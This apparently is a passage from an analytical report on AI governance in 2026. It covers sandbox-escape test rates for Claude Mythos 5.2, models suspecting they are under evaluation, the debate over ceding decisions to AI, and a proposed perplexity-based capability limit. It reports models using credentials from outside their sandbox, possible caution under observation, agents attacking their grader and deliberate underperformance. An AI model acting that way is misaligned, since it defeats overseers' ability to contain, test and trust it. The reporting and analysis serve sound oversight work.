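Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 at about the time of the second amendment and rated its risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes tests in which Anthropic put the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an enclosed computing environment) and watched whether it used files or credentials from outside. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5.

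The low rating does not contradict the determination, because the rating is about how one existing model behaves, not how fast later models will improve. METR had drawn the same distinction in its review of the July models.

But a faster pace can raise the total risk even if every model gets the same low rating. Suppose each new generation has a 2% chance of carrying a serious flaw that nobody notices. The chance of at least one such flaw in a year is about 8% with four generations and about 15% with eight. At the faster pace, each flaw also has more successors to spread to. Anthropic rates its models one at a time, so the total risk could grow without changing any rating.

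There is also reason to be cautious about the rating itself, because Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation.

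A model that considers whether it is being tested does not necessarily believe that it is, and it may behave just as well when it has no suspicions. But such tests provide little evidence of how it behaves then. If a model raises the possibility in 96% of 1,000 scenarios, only 40 show what it does otherwise. Even if it behaved perfectly in all 40, it could still misbehave in up to about 7% of similar cases. The fall from 39% to 3.1% is probably a real improvement, since it is large and Opus 5.5 scored about the same, but some of it could be caution under observation.

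### The argument over ceding decisions to AI

Six days after trading began, *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Axios, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will eventually hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited earlier remarks by Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Altman and Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, both said humans should stay in charge. Neither named Anthropic, but both run competing AI efforts and had an obvious interest in contrasting themselves with it.

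Amodei called the suggestion that he favours surrendering human free will "absurd", according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

The two accounts can both be true, since some staff may hold a view that their chief executive rejects. Employees' expectations about a distant superintelligence are also weak evidence about company policy. The phrase "free will" makes the dispute sound stranger than it is, because the dispute is about who should have authority over which decisions.

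Amodei's distinction fits his two examples but doesn't cover the decisions that matter most for recursive self-improvement. Choosing which behaviour to reward in the next Claude is a research task, so it looks more like driving than governing. But that choice could affect how a system used by hundreds of millions of people behaves, and voters have no say in it. Anthropic estimated that Claude already led more than a quarter of the company's research and development in August.

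Anthropic replied to Axios that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. That helps if the fear is that Claude will seize control, but not if people hand control over willingly, because a perfectly obedient model will accept whatever authority its developers give it. Anthropic is considering an RSP change to keep people in charge, which would be a better answer if adopted.

### OpenAI proposes a limit on superhuman AI

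On 30 November, the day Amodei announced the 14-day waiting period, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree to limit how far their models may exceed human ability. The limits would move over time, and a company could pass each one only after showing it had adequate safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that the two would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

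The idea resembles the first version of Anthropic's RSP, except that the limit would apply to every company, so none would have to stop while its rivals continued. It would work only if the companies could agree on how to measure capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each word, assigns a probability to every word that might come next. If p is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next, then

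perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

If a model gives the correct words in a three-word passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4. On average, it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1. A limit on improvement would be a score that models couldn't get below.

There is a good argument that perplexity, though a simple number, reflects how well a model understands text. Ilya Sutskever, Pachocki's predecessor, liked to give the example of a detective novel that ends with the name of the culprit. A model that can reliably predict that last word must have followed the plot. Perplexity also avoids the saturation that affected METR's study, since there is always more unpredictable text to test on. And developers can forecast it before they train a model, so a company would know whether a planned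 training run was likely to cross a limit.

Much of the evidence for that last point comes from Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, showed that models' error in predicting text falls smoothly as developers add computing power, data and parameters. On 4 December Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures for perplexity, a measure of this error, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He offered to work with OpenAI on the problem but argued against using perplexity as the yardstick.

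Kaplan first objects that perplexity leaves out much of what makes models capable. Developers also improve a model through reinforcement learning and by giving it tools and time to think, none of which has to improve its prediction of ordinary text. Ten thousand copies of a model working together have the same perplexity as one copy, though they can do far more damage.

OpenAI's history supports Kaplan's point. If nostalgebraist is right that reinforcement learning caused the jump in OpenAI's progress in 2024, a limit on perplexity might have missed one of the largest recent gains in capability.

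The second objection is that companies could easily game the measure. A limit would give them a reason to look weak rather than strong, as they normally want to on a test. Faking a good result takes some effort, but almost any model can be made to predict text badly. Even honest companies would have to settle details such as how to divide text into tokens. If two models predict a passage equally well overall, but one splits it into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their perplexities per token could be 7.4 and 12.2. Measuring per character would fix that problem, but not deliberate underperformance.

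Kaplan also argued that a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, because a company that had reached the limit would still want a better product and this would be the obvious way to get one. That could make models more dangerous, because a model rewarded for high scores can learn to cheat, as OpenAI's agents tried to do when they attacked the program grading them.

The word "superhuman" causes a further difficulty, because AI passed human level at predicting text years before it could do most office work. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues found in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) that people predicted text worse than even small models of the time. The gap between a model's perplexity and a person's is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous the model is. Companies would have to set the limits by comparing new models with earlier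 ones whose abilities they already knew.

Kaplan's argument against using perplexity as the only measure is the stronger one. Perplexity could still be useful as one of several measures, particularly for limiting the size of the initial training run. It is easiest to forecast at that stage, and evaluators with inside access could check it before later training changed the model. Tests of what the finished model can do would have to cover the rest, but those tests are running out of hard questions.

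Such a limit on capability would also do little about the problem Anthropic declared in November, because the acceleration threshold concerns how fast models improve. A company that doubled its pace would reach each limit in half the time and have half as long to prepare the safeguards needed to pass it. Amodei's proposed speed limits address that more directly, but they also need a measure of progress, and the RSP does not name one. The two companies could take up Kaplan's offer to work on this together, but users are suing both of them for allegedly agreeing to slow down.
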